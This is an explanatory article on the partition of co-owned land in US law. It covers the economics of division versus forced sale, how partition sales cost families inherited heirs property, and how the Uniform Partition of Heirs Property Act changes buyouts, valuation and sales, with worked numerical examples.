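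Miceli and Sirmans concluded from earlier cases that judges had developed a standard reflecting this trade-off. *Delfino* fits their account well. *Ark Land*, decided four years after their article, fits only if the heirs' attachment to a weekend farmhouse was worth several million dollars to them, or if the company's experts had greatly exaggerated its costs. A court can still defend the decision as fair, but it is hard to defend as a way of getting the most value out of the land.

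### Values that courts cannot see

The economic test depends on how much Nora values her attachment to the land, which only she knows. If it is really worth $20,000 to her, division yields only $280,000 of value and the court should sell, but she has an incentive to claim $70,000. Judges can look for outward signs of attachment, such as how long an owner has lived on the land and whether she works there. On this evidence, Vealencis had a much better case than the Caudill heirs.

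Chang and Fennell draw on Miceli and Sirmans for a rough rule that courts should divide large parcels with few owners. They doubt the rule is enough, partly because the likely result in court affects what owners do beforehand. Suppose a court would certainly sell the field and Nora can't afford to bid. Division would leave her $50,000 better off than a sale and cost Paul $20,000, so he can demand any payment between those sums for agreeing to divide. Nora and Paul should reach a deal, but they may spend a lot of time and money arguing over the $30,000 difference.

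If the court is certain to divide the property, an owner can make the opposite threat. Suppose Nora is only slightly attached to the field and values her half at $10,000 above its market price. Both siblings would be better off with a sale. But she can pretend that she will never sell and ask Paul for up to $20,000 to agree. If he does not believe her, they may end up with a division that neither wanted.

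A better auction might not solve this. If it made Nora bid everything the land was worth to her, Paul would be paid for part of her attachment to it, which would give him a reason to sue instead of agreeing to divide. Chang and Fennell conclude that finding out more accurately what owners want could lead to more lawsuits.

Delay also gives owners bargaining power. In *Justice Delayed Is Justice Denied*, Baucells and Lippman (2001) studied an owner of nearly all of an asset whose co-owner has a tiny share and refuses to sign a sale. In their model, the small owner can extract a payment that depends on the asset's value, the wait for a court ruling and how much the large owner loses by waiting. If money loses 5 percent of its value each year, a two-year wait to sell a $1 million asset costs $97,500 before legal fees. The small owner can ask for part of that amount, however small the share.

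In practice, delays can be much longer. A New Jersey judge found that dividing one property three ways would not be fair. About twenty years later, the owners still could not agree how to divide, market or sell it, and they went to trial in September 2025, according to an opinion from New Jersey Courts.

In Taiwan, about 92.6 percent of co-owners who wanted to end their co-ownership agreed on a partition, according to a study by Chang that Chang and Fennell cite. When Taiwanese courts had to decide, they ordered a pure division in about 20 percent of cases and a pure sale in about 20 percent. In the other 60 percent or so, they ordered partial partition, which gives land to some owners and money to others.

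Chang and Fennell think American courts should make more use of this middle course. In their example, Ann, Burt and Casper own equal shares of a property with a family home and a garage apartment. The whole property would sell for $250,000. If it were divided, the part with the home would sell for $150,000 and the part with the apartment for $50,000. Casper, a poor musician, has lived in the apartment for 20 years and values it at $105,000 above its market price. Ann values the property at $50,000 above its market price, but only if she can have all of it. Burt only wants his money.

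If Ann buys everything, the property is worth $300,000 to her. If Casper keeps the apartment and the court sells the rest, the total value is $305,000. A court that looked only at market prices would miss this $5,000 gain, because partial partition reduces the property's market value by $50,000.

To reveal these values, Chang and Fennell propose that each owner who wants to keep some land mark it on a plan and state what it is worth to them. The court adds the market value of the rest and treats each total as a bid. Casper's $305,000 beats Ann's $300,000, so he keeps the apartment and the home sells for $150,000. He also pays $53,333, which together with the sale price would be enough to bring Ann and Burt up to two thirds of his total.

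The owners receive only part of the money. Ann gets $25,000, which brings her to a third of her own bid. Burt gets $8,333, which brings him to a third of the market price, so he has no reason to sue in the hope of profiting from Casper's attachment to the property. The remaining $20,000 goes to a fund for mediation or court costs. Since the owners lose that money by going to court, they also have a reason to settle first.

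Chang and Fennell accept that owners could still misstate their values, and they call for formal modeling and experiments. In their own example, Casper, the owner the scheme is meant to protect, would have to pay slightly more than the $50,000 that his part of the property would sell for. He could not borrow the full amount against that part, so he could still lose his home for lack of cash.

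## How did partition sales cost families inherited land?

In the United States, the most criticized partition sales have involved heirs property, inherited land that relatives own together as tenants in common. Heirs property usually arises when a landowner dies without a will. If there are several heirs under state law, each takes an undivided share without anyone having to go to court or sign a new deed, so the county's records may still list the dead owner for decades.

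Many Americans die without a will. Mitchell (2019), in *Historic Partition Law Reform*, cites studies in which between 41 and 68 percent of people had none. Mitchell, a law professor and the principal drafter of the Uniform Act, writes as an advocate of reform as well as a scholar. He also reports a large racial gap. In one study, 64 percent of white respondents had a will, compared with only 24 percent of Black respondents. Education does not explain the difference, since Black respondents with a college degree were less likely to have a will (32 percent) than white respondents who had not finished high school (57 percent).

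Scholars have suggested that Black landowners distrusted the courts, or that they had little access to lawyers after the Civil War. Mitchell finds the second explanation plausible but notes that nobody has tested either rigorously. In a 2019 interview, Texas Public Radio's *ProPublica Report*, the reporter Lizzie Presser explained that some families thought leaving land to all the heirs together would protect it.

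### How the shares shrink

Suppose Samuel, a widower, owns an 80-acre farm worth $400,000 and dies without a will. His four children, Alice, Ben, Clara and David, each inherit a quarter. Assume that they and their own children also die without wills or surviving spouses.

| Samuel's child | Samuel's grandchildren | Share of each | Samuel's great-grandchildren | Share of each | Value of each share |
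|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Alice | 2 | 1/8 | 4 | 1/16 | $25,000 |
| Ben | 3 | 1/12 | 9 | 1/36 | $11,111 |
| Clara | 5 | 1/20 | 20 | 1/80 | $5,000 |
| David | 1 | 1/4 | 3 | 1/12 | $33,333 |

After three generations the farm has 36 owners. Their shares depend on how many children each ancestor had, so each of David's grandchildren has a larger share than six of Clara's grandchildren combined. In real families, according to Mitchell, it is not uncommon for 30, 40 or 50 people to own heirs property together, and sometimes hundreds do.

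This can work for a long time. Suppose June, one of Alice's grandchildren, lives in the farmhouse and pays the property tax, and the others are content to visit.

### From one small share to the whole farm

Marcus, one of Clara's grandchildren, lives in another state and has never seen the farm. An investor offers him $2,000 for his share. Marcus has never received any money from the farm, so he accepts, probably without realizing that he has put June's home at risk. In a survey Mitchell cites, about three quarters of heirs property owners believed a sale of the land needed every owner's consent.

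The investor is now a cotenant and can sue for partition, however small the share. The investor asks for a sale, arguing that nobody could sensibly cut 80 acres into 36 parcels. That is true, but the judge does not have to create 36 parcels. When judges divide land among three or more owners, they often give one parcel to the owner who wants to leave and let the others keep the rest together. Here the investor could take land worth $5,000, perhaps a single acre, and the family could keep the other 79.

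Yet Mitchell writes that from the early to mid-1900s, a number of judges across the country began routinely ordering sales even when they could have divided the land. Some did so at the request of an outsider who had just bought a tiny share, over the objections of relatives who owned nearly all of the property.

The farm then goes to auction. In most states, Mitchell explains, partition sales follow the procedure for selling a debtor's property to pay a court judgment. In many states, the auction can take place 10 to 15 days after the order, with little publicity and no chance for buyers to inspect the land. The winner usually has to pay immediately in cash.

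Suppose the investor wins with a bid of $160,000. The suit and the sale, including the investor's lawyer, cost $20,000, which leaves $140,000 for the owners to share. June receives $8,750 for a share worth $25,000 and has to leave her home. The 35 relatives together receive $138,250 for shares worth $395,000. The investor gets back $1,750 as a co-owner and so has paid $160,250 in all for a $400,000 farm.

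Nearly all of the investor's profit came from the auction. The discount on Marcus's share was worth only $3,000, but buying the share gave the investor the right to ask for a sale.

### Why relatives could not match the bid

In principle, the family should be able to outbid the investor easily, because it gets back most of what it pays. If the 35 relatives together won the auction at $200,000, they would get back $177,750 after costs. Keeping the farm would therefore cost them $22,250, or about $636 each.

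But co-owners who bid at the auction must produce the full $200,000 unless the court credits them with their own shares. Many families with heirs property own land but have little cash. They generally can't borrow the money either, because lenders do not usually accept an undivided share as security. *Heirs' Property and Land Fractionation*, a U.S. Forest Service collection edited by Johnson Gaither, Carpenter and colleagues (2019), likewise notes that creditors typically refuse heirs property as collateral. The investor, by contrast, can pay with savings or borrow against other property.

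The relatives also have to organize a joint bid within a couple of weeks, and some may not know about the case. Rules published by the North Carolina General Assembly let the person who sues notify owners who are unknown or cannot be found by printing a notice in a local newspaper once a week for three weeks. A cousin who left the state 30 years ago is unlikely to see it. If these owners do not appear, the court appoints someone with no interest in the property to represent them.

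According to Mitchell, courts almost never overturn a partition sale on the ground that the price was too low. He says Texas appears to be the only state that requires a fair market price at every partition sale, and Texas lawyers have led him to think that courts there often fail to enforce the rule.

### The double discount

Mitchell, Malpezzi and Green (2010) argue in *Forced Sale Risk* that the price at a partition sale should not be treated as the land's market value, as some judges and scholars have done, because a market price assumes a willing seller and enough time to find buyers. They also suggest that minority owners may suffer a "double discount", losing money once because the sale is forced, as any owner would, and again because of their race. If a forced sale cut the price of Samuel's farm by 30 percent, it would bring $280,000, and a further discount of 10 percent would reduce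 that to $252,000.

The evidence for the first discount is much stronger than the evidence for the second, which the article raises only as a possibility. The article opens with two disputes over compulsory purchase in Madison, Wisconsin. The state university paid $2.1 million for a popular student bar that an independent appraiser had valued at $1.1 million. At about the same time, the city offered four minority landlords $1.37 million for seven apartment buildings with an assessed value of $2.27 million. The city later raised its offers, but every landlord still received less than the assessed value.

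The article concedes that the city's final offers may have been fair, because property prices had been falling. The bar's owners had also hired lobbyists and run an expensive publicity campaign, so the difference may have had more to do with money and attention than with race. Neither dispute was about partition. A racial discount is plausible, but these two cases are weak evidence for it.

Even the size of the first discount is uncertain. Most of the statistical research concerns foreclosures, in which a lender takes a house because the owner has not repaid a loan. *Forced Sales and House Prices* (2011) estimated an average discount of about 27 percent, with larger discounts for cheap houses in cheap neighborhoods. Conklin, Coulson and colleagues (2023) found a discount of only about 5 percent after using appraisers' reports to account for differences in the houses' quality and condition.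 On a $400,000 property, these estimates imply losses of about $108,000 and $20,000.

Partition auctions may well bring steeper discounts than foreclosures, given the short notice and lack of inspections. In some partition cases from a 2001 Associated Press series on Black land loss, the land appeared to have sold for less than 20 percent of its market value. But the reporters were investigating abuses, so their cases do not show the average discount. The 60 percent discount in the example of Samuel's farm is realistic for a bad case, but not necessarily a typical one.

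### Counting heirs property

There is no national register of heirs property, so researchers look for signs of it in tax records. Dobbs and Johnson Gaither (2023), in *How Much Heirs’ Property Is There?*, searched data from November 2021 for phrases beside the owner's name such as "heirs of", "estate" and "et al." They found 444,172 parcels nationwide, covering 9.2 million acres and worth $41.3 billion.

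These figures are almost certainly too low. The data lacked market values for eight states, including California. The method also found only 471 parcels in Philadelphia, whereas the Pew Charitable Trusts had found 10,407 properties there by matching owners' names to Social Security death records.

Thomson and Bailey (2023) used a weighted index of four variables to identify likely heirs property in 11 states in the South and Appalachia (Bailey, Dobbs and colleagues 2023). This approach finds properties that a search for phrases would miss, but it can also include some with a single living owner. The two methods give very different results for North Carolina. Dobbs and Johnson Gaither found about 302,000 acres worth $2.3 billion, while the Auburn University estimate quoted by NC State (2024) is 537,000 acres worth $8.8 billion.

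Accounting Today's *With $243B in wealth at risk, here's how to spot heirs' property* puts the national value much higher, at $243 billion. That figure covers the estimated 3.8 percent of property owners who have unclear titles or early signs of them, a broader group than Dobbs and Johnson Gaither tried to count.

The popular figure of $28 billion for Black-owned heirs property in the South is wrong. Dobbs and Johnson Gaither explain that it came from a preliminary, unpublished calculation by Johnson Gaither, which covered heirs property in the South regardless of the owners' race. Equal Justice Initiative's *Brothers Jailed for Eight Years for Refusing to Leave Their Land* (2019) uses this figure in repeating a press claim that more than a third of Black-owned land in the South is heirs property, some 3.5 million acres worth over $28 billion. The one-third share probably comes from a study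 of ten counties in the late 1970s. A 1980 survey put the share somewhat higher, at about 3.8 million of 9 million Black-owned acres in five states.

### How much Black-owned land did partition take?

According to Mitchell, African Americans acquired at least 16 million acres of farmland between the Civil War and 1920. *Lost Inheritance* (Reznickova, 2023) reports that Black farmers lost nearly 90 percent of their farmland during the twentieth century. Partition was only one cause. Mitchell also lists violence, discrimination by the Department of Agriculture, foreclosure, tax sales and compulsory purchase by the government.

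The Nation's *African Americans Have Lost Untold Acres of Land Over the Last Century* attributes about half of the Black-owned farmland lost in the South since 1969 to partition sales. That share is hard to check because basic counts are missing. North Carolina courts receive about 500 partition cases a year, but the state's court statistics do not record how many involve heirs property, according to The Urban News' *Equity Erased*.

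The evidence from particular places is more convincing. Until about 1950, Black families owned a substantial part of Hilton Head Island in South Carolina. Mitchell writes that speculators then used partition suits to force the sale of a very large number of parcels, and Black landownership on the island collapsed. Some researchers estimate that Hispanic owners in New Mexico also lost a million acres or more after the Mexican-American War through partition suits, many of them dubious, in which the land sold for a small fraction of its value.

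The best-known recent count comes from Carteret County, on the North Carolina coast. Presser studied every heirs property case in the county over a decade for an investigation that ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, published with the New Yorker in 2019. According to the blog Boing Boing, 42 percent of those who lost them were Black, in a county that was 94 percent white.

The disparity is striking, and Presser examined all the cases, so she cannot have picked only the worst. However, a better comparison than the county's population would be Black families' share of its heirs property. If they owned 42 percent of that property, they would account for about 42 percent of the losses even if the courts treated everyone alike, and the disparity would come from who held land in this form. Presser also chose a county where the problem was severe, so her percentage may not apply elsewhere.

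Her article is also known for the story of Melvin Davis and Licurtis Reels, brothers who spent eight years in jail for refusing to leave their family's waterfront land in Carteret County. Their family did not lose that land in a partition sale. The North Carolina Court of Appeals recounted the land's history in *Adams Creek Associates v. Davis* (2013). Elijah Reels bought 65 acres in 1911 and lost them to the county over unpaid taxes in 1944. His son Mitchell bought them back the next month. Mitchell died without a will in 1971, and five years later a court confirmed that his heirs owned the land.

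In 1978, his brother Shedrick applied to register part of it in his own name under the state's Torrens Act, which lets a court issue a title that is very hard to challenge. Shedrick had a 1950 deed from Elijah and claimed to have occupied the land ever since. The next year the court awarded him 13.25 acres by adverse possession, a doctrine that gives land to someone who has openly occupied it as their own for long enough. He sold it in 1985, and it soon passed to the company Adams Creek Associates. The brothers defied court orders to stay off the land, and a judge jailed them for contempt in 2011. The family lost this inherited land through adverse possession, so reforming partition law would not have prevented the loss.

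### Harms of unclear title

Families with heirs property often also lack documents proving who the owners are. The Lincoln Institute of Land Policy's *Understanding Heirs Property* quotes a specialist who considers this the real challenge for most of them. Missing documents and the risk of a partition sale can each occur without the other. If Nora and Paul inherited their house through probate, they would have a clear title, but either could still force a sale. An only child who inherits a house and never files any papers has no co-owner who could sue for partition, but may be unable to prove ownership.

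Suppose a hurricane tears the roof off June's farmhouse. To get repair aid, she has to prove that she owns the house, but the deed names Samuel, who died long before she was born. She can't get a mortgage to pay for the work either. The Equal Justice Initiative, citing ProPublica, reports that an estimated $165 million in recovery money went unclaimed after Hurricane Katrina because of title problems. Farmers have had similar trouble getting federal loans. In 2018, Congress allowed them to apply for Department of Agriculture programs with other evidence, such as a written agreement among the heirs.

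Unclear title can also reduce a property's value even when nobody is trying to force a sale. In Dallas, bc (2019) found that single-family heirs properties were valued about 10 percent below neighboring houses. Poor repair may explain some of that gap, though owners who cannot borrow have trouble paying for repairs. Wright (2023) adds that property tax, adverse possession and probate rules often penalize the heirs who manage the property.

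One remedy is an affidavit of heirship, a sworn statement of who the dead owner's heirs are, usually from someone who knew the family. The heirs file it with the county's land records. It is cheaper than probate, and some agencies and lenders accept it. But it is only evidence, so an heir it leaves out can still claim a share. It also doesn't reduce the number of owners. June would still own a sixteenth of the farm, and an investor could use the list of names to look for an heir willing to sell.

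To own the farm outright, June would have to trace the other 35 heirs and persuade each to sell or give her their share. That takes money and legal help as well as better laws. Jill Apter, who co-wrote a national survey of programs for these owners, says in BC Law Magazine's article on the survey, *New Insights into Heirs’ Property*, that "[h]eirs’ property challenges cannot be addressed through legal reform alone."

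### Heirs who want to sell

Partition also has a legitimate use for heirs who want their money. Marcus owned a share worth $5,000 on paper, but he could not live on the farm in practice, borrow against his share, or sell the whole farm without 35 other signatures. Asset Funders Network's *New Jersey State Level Policy Scan of Law Impacting Heirs Property* says that when many heirs own a property, it may be impossible for any one of them to benefit from its value. If the law abolished partition, an outsider would probably offer Marcus even less than $2,000, because his share would no longer include the right to force a sale.

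Partition can help the neighbors too. Raphael Bostic, then president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, wrote in his foreword to the Forest Service collection that some families abandon heirs property because they cannot or do not want to maintain it, and that this abandonment lowers the value of nearby homes. A sale would at least pass such a property to someone who wants it.

These are good reasons to let heirs leave, but not to hold a rushed cash auction. If Marcus had kept his share, he would have received only $1,750 from the sale of the farm, less than the investor paid him. A sale through an estate agent at the full $400,000, with costs of 6 percent, would have brought him $4,700. June would still have lost her home, so both would have done better if she had bought his share at its appraised value of $5,000. The Uniform Act gives relatives a similar chance to buy before a court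 considers a sale.

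## What does the Uniform Partition of Heirs Property Act change?

The Uniform Act changes what a court must do after a co-owner of inherited land sues for partition. The judge first sets a fair value for the whole property and lets the other owners buy the share of anyone who asked for a sale. If they don't, the judge must try to divide the property. If the judge orders a sale instead, it normally goes through a real estate broker rather than an auction.

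The Uniform Law Commission's *Uniform Partition of Heirs Property Act* (2010) contains the Act's text and official comments. The Commission is a nonprofit whose volunteer lawyers, judges and professors draft laws for states to adopt, so the Act applies only where a legislature has enacted it, sometimes with changes.

The drafters took many of the Act's rules from private contracts. Wealthy families who own land together often pay a lawyer to write an agreement, which almost always requires an owner who wants to leave to offer their share to the others first. The drafters wanted to give similar protection to families who have no such agreement and so fall under the ordinary rules of tenancy in common.

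### Which property counts

Heirs property, as the Act defines it, is real estate that meets these conditions on the day someone files the suit:

- The owners are tenants in common, and no agreement on partition binds all of them.
- At least one owner got their title from a relative, living or dead.
- Relatives hold at least 20 percent of the property, or one person who got title from a relative holds at least 20 percent, or at least 20 percent of the owners are relatives.

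The Act covers land passed on by will or gift as well as land inherited without a will. But at least one co-owner must have gotten title from a relative, and it isn't enough for the co-owners to be related to each other. If Nora and Paul bought their house together as tenants in common, the Act does not protect them. It applies once Paul dies and Lena inherits his half, or if he gives her a small part of his share while he is alive.

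The Act does not cover joint tenancies. If Nora and Paul's mother had given them the house as joint tenants, one of them would have to sever the joint tenancy before either could use the Act. Severance can therefore better protect a co-owner against a forced sale, as well as end the right of survivorship.

The 20 percent tests are easy to meet because any one of them is enough. Suppose an investor bought up Samuel's farm until only June and one cousin were left, each with a sixteenth. The two would hold 12.5 percent of the land, but the Act would still apply because they would be two of its three owners. Going by the Act's wording alone, the investor might avoid it by dividing the other seven eighths among nine companies, since two relatives among eleven owners are only 18 percent.

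The Act requires the judge in every suit to partition real estate to decide whether the land is heirs property. According to the official comments, a party can challenge the final order if the judge skipped this step. In a 2022 Alabama Supreme Court case, a concurring judge read this to mean that a party can bring the challenge even if the land was not heirs property.

### Notice and valuation

The Act sets a series of deadlines, most of which run from a notice that the court sends.

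| Step | Who acts | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Put up a sign on the land, if the suit relies on published notice | The person who sued | 10 days after the judge finds that it may be heirs property |
| Announce the appraised value | The court | 10 days after the appraiser files it |
| Object to the appraisal | Any party | 30 days after the court sends notice |
| Elect to buy out those who want a sale | Any other co-owner | 45 days after the court sends notice |
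| Pay for the share | Each buyer | Until a date the court sets, at least 60 days after it announces who may buy |
| Cover a missing payment | Buyers who have already paid | 20 days after the court sends notice |
| Agree on a broker | The parties | 10 days after the judge orders an open-market sale |
| Report an offer that meets the court's value | The broker | 7 days after receiving it |

The sign is for owners who would otherwise have to spot a newspaper notice to learn of the suit. It announces the suit and identifies the property and the court, and the judge may require it to name the parties. June, who lives on the farm, would see it and could phone her cousins, but a relative who left the state 30 years ago would still depend on someone calling. The Act otherwise leaves a state's rules for delivering court papers unchanged.

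If the judge appoints commissioners to advise on a division, they must be impartial and have no part in the suit.

The judge normally appoints a licensed appraiser with no interest in the outcome to estimate what the property would be worth if one person owned all of it. The judge must then hold a hearing, even if nobody objects to the appraisal, and can consider other evidence of the value. The judge sets the value before deciding anything about division or sale, so the owners know the price before they have to choose whether to buy.

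The Act offers two ways to avoid the cost of an appraisal. The owners can agree on a value or on a cheaper method, such as averaging two brokers' opinions. But all of them must agree, including any who cannot be found, so this will seldom help a large family. The judge can also set the value after a hearing if an appraisal would cost more than it is worth as evidence.

### The cotenant buyout

Suppose the judge values an inherited house at $240,000. Tom owns half of it, his sister Ruth a quarter and their cousin Vera an eighth. An investor has bought the last eighth from another cousin and asks the court for a sale. The court must now notify everyone that any owner who did not ask for a sale may buy the investor's share. The price is the investor's fraction of the whole house's value, which is one eighth of $240,000, or $30,000.

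Tom and Ruth elect to buy and Vera declines. The court splits the purchase in proportion to what the buyers already own:

buyer's payment = price of the share × buyer's fraction ÷ combined fractions of all buyers

Tom and Ruth together own three quarters of the house. Ruth's quarter is one third of that, so she pays $10,000. Tom's half is two thirds, so he pays $20,000.

| Owner | Share before | Money | Share after | Value of share after |
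|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Investor | 1/8 | Receives $30,000 | None | $0 |
| Ruth | 1/4 | Pays $10,000 | 7/24 | $70,000 |
| Tom | 1/2 | Pays $20,000 | 7/12 | $140,000 |
| Vera | 1/8 | None | 1/8 | $30,000 |

If Ruth cannot find her $10,000 in time, Tom can complete the purchase by paying it himself, and he then owns five eighths of the house. Vera cannot pay it, because only buyers who have already paid may cover the shortfall. If Tom doesn't have the money either, the whole buyout fails and the investor keeps the full eighth. The Oregon Law Commission's *OLC UPHPA Section 7 Cotenant Buyout*, a flow chart of the procedure, therefore advises anyone who elects to buy to be prepared to pay for the entire share.

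A co-owner who offers to cover another buyer's unpaid share may have to deposit more than they end up paying. In an example from the official comments, one of three buyers fails to pay $2,500, and each of the other two wants to cover it. Both must deposit the full $2,500. The court then splits the unpaid amount between them in proportion to their original shares, keeps $1,388.89 from one and $1,111.11 from the other, and refunds the rest.

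The drafters expected the buyout to take at most four to six months after the judge sets the value. That is slow for an investor but quick for a family that has to raise money, though it gives the family more time than an auction two weeks after the order.

### Who has to sell

Under the text of the Act, a co-owner can lose their share in this mandatory buyout only if they ask for a sale, not if they ask for the property to be divided. The Uniform Law Commission's short summary of the law, *The Uniform Partition of Heirs Property Act*, refers more loosely to buying out the co-owner who seeks partition.

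The drafters reasoned that a person who asks for a sale has already chosen money over land. Courts have traditionally justified forced sales as a way to let such owners leave, and a buyout does this without forcing out those who want to stay. An owner who asks for division wants to keep some of the land, and one who is only defending the suit may want to keep things as they are. The rule also makes the purchase cheaper, because Tom and Ruth need $30,000 to stop the investor's request for a sale and don't need another $30,000 to buy Vera's share.

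Relatives who ask for a sale can be bought out just as outsiders can. If Vera joined the investor's request, Tom and Ruth would have to buy both eighths, for $60,000, or neither. An investor who hopes the buyout will fail therefore has a reason to recruit relatives who would like some cash. And if Tom asked for a sale while the investor did not, the investor could buy Tom's half for $120,000. A relative who answers a lawsuit by agreeing that the house should be sold may not realize that this could let the other owners buy their share.

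The investor could try to avoid the buyout by asking only for division. Underwood (2023) explains in *The Complete Guide to the Partition of Real Property Act (Part 4)* that under California's version of the Act, the court then skips the buyout and considers whether to divide the property. This gains the investor little if the property is a single house, because the judge must dismiss the suit when division would do too much harm and nobody has asked for a sale. A Georgia appeals court held in *Matabane v. Whatley* (2022) that the judge must properly consider division first.

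An investor might also ask for division first and switch to a sale later. The model text sets no deadline for choosing between them, though a later request for a sale should presumably trigger the buyout too. Alabama requires every party to choose in its first court filing, according to the North Carolina General Assembly's comparison of state versions, *Uniform Partition of Heirs Property Act* (2017).

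Only people who want a sale have to sell, with one exception. Suppose Vera received the court papers and never responded. Within the same 45 days, Tom or Ruth could ask the judge for permission to buy her eighth too, at the same price of $30,000. The judge must hold a hearing and may refuse. The purchase can go ahead only after they have paid for the investor's share.

The drafters added this provision so that active owners could take control of the property in families where dozens of others take no part. They warned judges that people fail to appear for many reasons. Some cannot afford a lawyer, and others do not believe a court could take their share. Underwood thinks the provision may be misguided, because the judge will hear about Vera mainly from the relatives who want to buy her out. This is a serious problem because, although the full price protects Vera's money, she might have wanted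 to keep her part of the house, and the Act does not require anyone to find out why she was silent. A judge could reduce the risk by refusing the buyout unless the buyers show they tried to speak to her.

### Full price for a small share

An outsider would normally pay much less than $30,000 for the investor's eighth of the house. Valuers deduct once because a small owner has little control, and again because a tenancy in common is unstable. If the deductions totaled 40 percent, the share would sell for $18,000.

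The buyout formula removes both deductions. The appraiser values the house as if it had one owner, and the court multiplies that value by one eighth, so the buyout price doesn't depend on what a one-eighth share would sell for separately.

The drafters admitted that this probably overvalues the share. They accepted it because the arithmetic is simple and the extra money compensates the owner for being forced to sell to the others. The investor could also expect roughly the same amount from a good sale of the whole house, which would bring him an eighth of the price, less costs. A discounted price would let Tom and Ruth profit at the expense of a relative who needed to leave.

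An investor can still make some money from the difference. On Marcus's share of Samuel's farm, the gain would be $3,000 before legal fees, which would soon use it up. The same investor made nearly $240,000 from the auction.

The family also needs only $5,000 in cash, instead of the $200,000 it needed to win the auction. If all 35 relatives take part, June pays about $316. If nobody else helps, she can buy the share herself for $5,000 and keep the farm in the family.

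The buyout is much less useful against a large owner. If a judge had valued the Caudill family's land at the $500,000 it later sold for, the heirs would have needed $337,500 to buy out Ark Land's 67.5 percent.

### Division before sale

If the other owners do not buy all the shares of those who want a sale, or if someone who asked for division is still an owner after the buyout, the judge must order division unless it would cause "great" or "manifest" prejudice to the owners as a group. Each state chooses which adjective to use. Because the test concerns the whole group, an investor should not be able to prevent division just by showing that it would make one parcel less profitable.

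The judge must weigh these factors:

- whether it is practicable to divide the property
- whether the parcels would together be worth materially less than the whole, given how a court-ordered sale would probably take place
- how long an owner and that owner's relatives have owned or occupied it
- any owner's sentimental attachment to it, including its importance to their ancestors
- how an owner lawfully uses it, and how much losing that use would hurt them
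- how far the owners have paid their shares of taxes, insurance and other costs, or have helped with upkeep
- anything else that is relevant.

A judge cannot treat any one factor as decisive without weighing the others. This rule is more cautious than the one in *Ark Land*, although the official comments cite that case with approval. A judge must consider long ownership and attachment to the property but might still decide that a large loss of value matters more.

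The price comparison depends on how the property would be sold. A farm might sell for $600,000 whole or $520,000 in pieces. If a rushed auction would bring only $450,000, division is better for the owners even financially. The official comments make this point, but the Act also makes an ordinary market sale the usual method, and such a sale might bring close to $600,000. That weakens one of the arguments against ordering a sale.

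Judges could already keep relatives' shares together when they divided land. The Act requires them to do so if two or more owners ask, so an investor can no longer argue that Samuel's farm must be sold because it cannot be split into 36 parcels. If some relatives are missing, the judge sets aside land for them, and under optional wording that states can adopt, that land stays undivided among them.

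The judge can also order owelty, a payment between co-owners that makes up for differences in the value of their parcels. According to the Act's comments, an owner's willingness to pay for a better parcel is not enough reason to give them one if the land can be divided fairly without such a payment.

The preference for division can work against an heir as well as an investor. In *Atkinson v. Land Endeavors* (2025), a Texas case West describes, a father had left 152 acres to his three daughters. Two sold their shares to outsiders, who sued for partition. The third, Paula Atkinson, declined the buyout and asked for a sale, arguing that smaller parcels would lose investment value and complicate the oil and gas operations there. The trial judge found that the land could be divided.

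For a single house, the preference will usually make little difference. Underwood adds that in much of California, state rules on subdividing land make physical partition impossible even where the land itself would allow it. He also notes that appeals courts in Georgia and Alabama do not require trial judges to write a detailed analysis of each factor. A family therefore has little basis for arguing on appeal that the judge did not give enough weight to its history on the land.

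### Sale through a broker

If Tom and Ruth cannot raise the $30,000 and the judge finds that dividing the house would cause great prejudice, the judge will order a sale. It must be an open-market sale unless sealed bids or an auction would bring the owners more money and be in their interest as a group.

The owners can choose a licensed broker together. If they cannot agree, the judge appoints one with no stake in the sale. The judge sets the commission in either case. The broker first offers the house for at least $240,000. If a buyer offers that much, the broker must report the buyer's identity, the price, the terms, the commission arrangements and what the owners owe to lenders with a claim on the property. An owner who suspects that the broker is selling to a friend can at least check these details.

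With selling costs of 6 percent, a sale at $240,000 leaves $225,600. The relatives lose the house but keep most of its value, with Tom receiving $112,800, Ruth $56,400, and Vera $28,200. The investor receives the other $28,200.

The house can still sell for less than the court's value. If no buyer offers $240,000 within a reasonable time, which the Act does not define, the judge holds another hearing. The judge can then accept the highest offer, set a new value and keep the house on the market, or order sealed bids or an auction. A family could still face the kind of auction the drafters wanted to avoid, but only after an ordinary sale had failed.

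A co-owner who buys the property at any of these sales gets credit for their share of the proceeds. If Tom bought the house for $240,000, he would need about $120,000 in cash before costs. If he, Ruth and Vera bought it together, they would need only about $30,000, the same as in the buyout. Relatives could not count on this credit at the older auctions. The investor can use it too, but it is worth much less to them because they own only an eighth.

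### Limits of the Act

The drafters deliberately left the right to partition unchanged. An investor can still buy one eightieth of a farm, sue for partition and put the family through a valuation and several hearings. A family that cannot buy the investor's share, have the land divided or outbid other buyers will still lose the farm.

The Act does not apply if a partition agreement binds all the owners. The agreement must be in writing or some other retrievable form, such as an electronic file, but the owners do not have to record it with the county. A will that merely leaves a house to three children in equal shares does not count. Families can therefore agree to terms that are better or worse for them than the Act's. The Act also does not cover property owned by a company or a trust. The Uniform Law Commission estimates in *Why Your State Should Adopt the Uniform Partition of Heirs Property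 Act* (2026) that the Act covers only a small percentage of partition suits.

It also provides no money, so buyers usually have to use savings or borrow from relatives. The drafters thought many families of modest means could manage this because the shares for sale are often small. That is plausible for June's $316 but not for half of a house in an expensive city. Congress has given people in adopting states priority for certain federal loans, including loans for the legal costs of clearing title, but a family might not get one before the court's deadline.

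In *The Anticommons Intersection of Heirs Property and Gentrification*, White (2023) lists the buyout provision, the "manifest prejudice" test and problems of access and expense among the Act's limitations. Legal fees are a large part of the expense. According to Alabama's official comments, the Act does not regulate these fees, so each state's existing rules still apply. In many states, owners who fail to prevent a sale must help pay the lawyer of the person who asked for it. Where courts award such fees, the amount is usually 10 percent of the sale price, or $24,000 on a $240,000 house.

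## Has the Act stopped unwanted sales?

The Act has probably prevented some unwanted sales, but nobody has reliably measured how many. People who work with heirs in Georgia believe it has made inherited homes less attractive to investors. In New York City, however, companies were still buying shares from heirs and suing for partition in 2024, more than four years after the state adopted its version.

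### How many states have adopted it

Fed Communities' *Losing the family home, with ripples down the bloodline* gives 24 as the number of states that have adopted the Act, while Bazile (2026), in *Understanding and Quantifying Heirs’ Property in New York City*, gives 26 as of August 2025. The counts probably differ because some lists include the District of Columbia and the U.S. Virgin Islands, which have also adopted the Act. Accounting Today counts at least two dozen states plus those two.

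Rhode Island's governor signed the Act on 19 June 2026. One of its sponsors said 26 other states had already enacted it, according to the Rhode Island General Assembly's *New law to protect against loss of inherited family homes* (2026). If that number includes the District of Columbia and the Virgin Islands, Rhode Island was the 25th state to enact it. Legislators in several other states introduced bills in 2026, so the total may have risen since.

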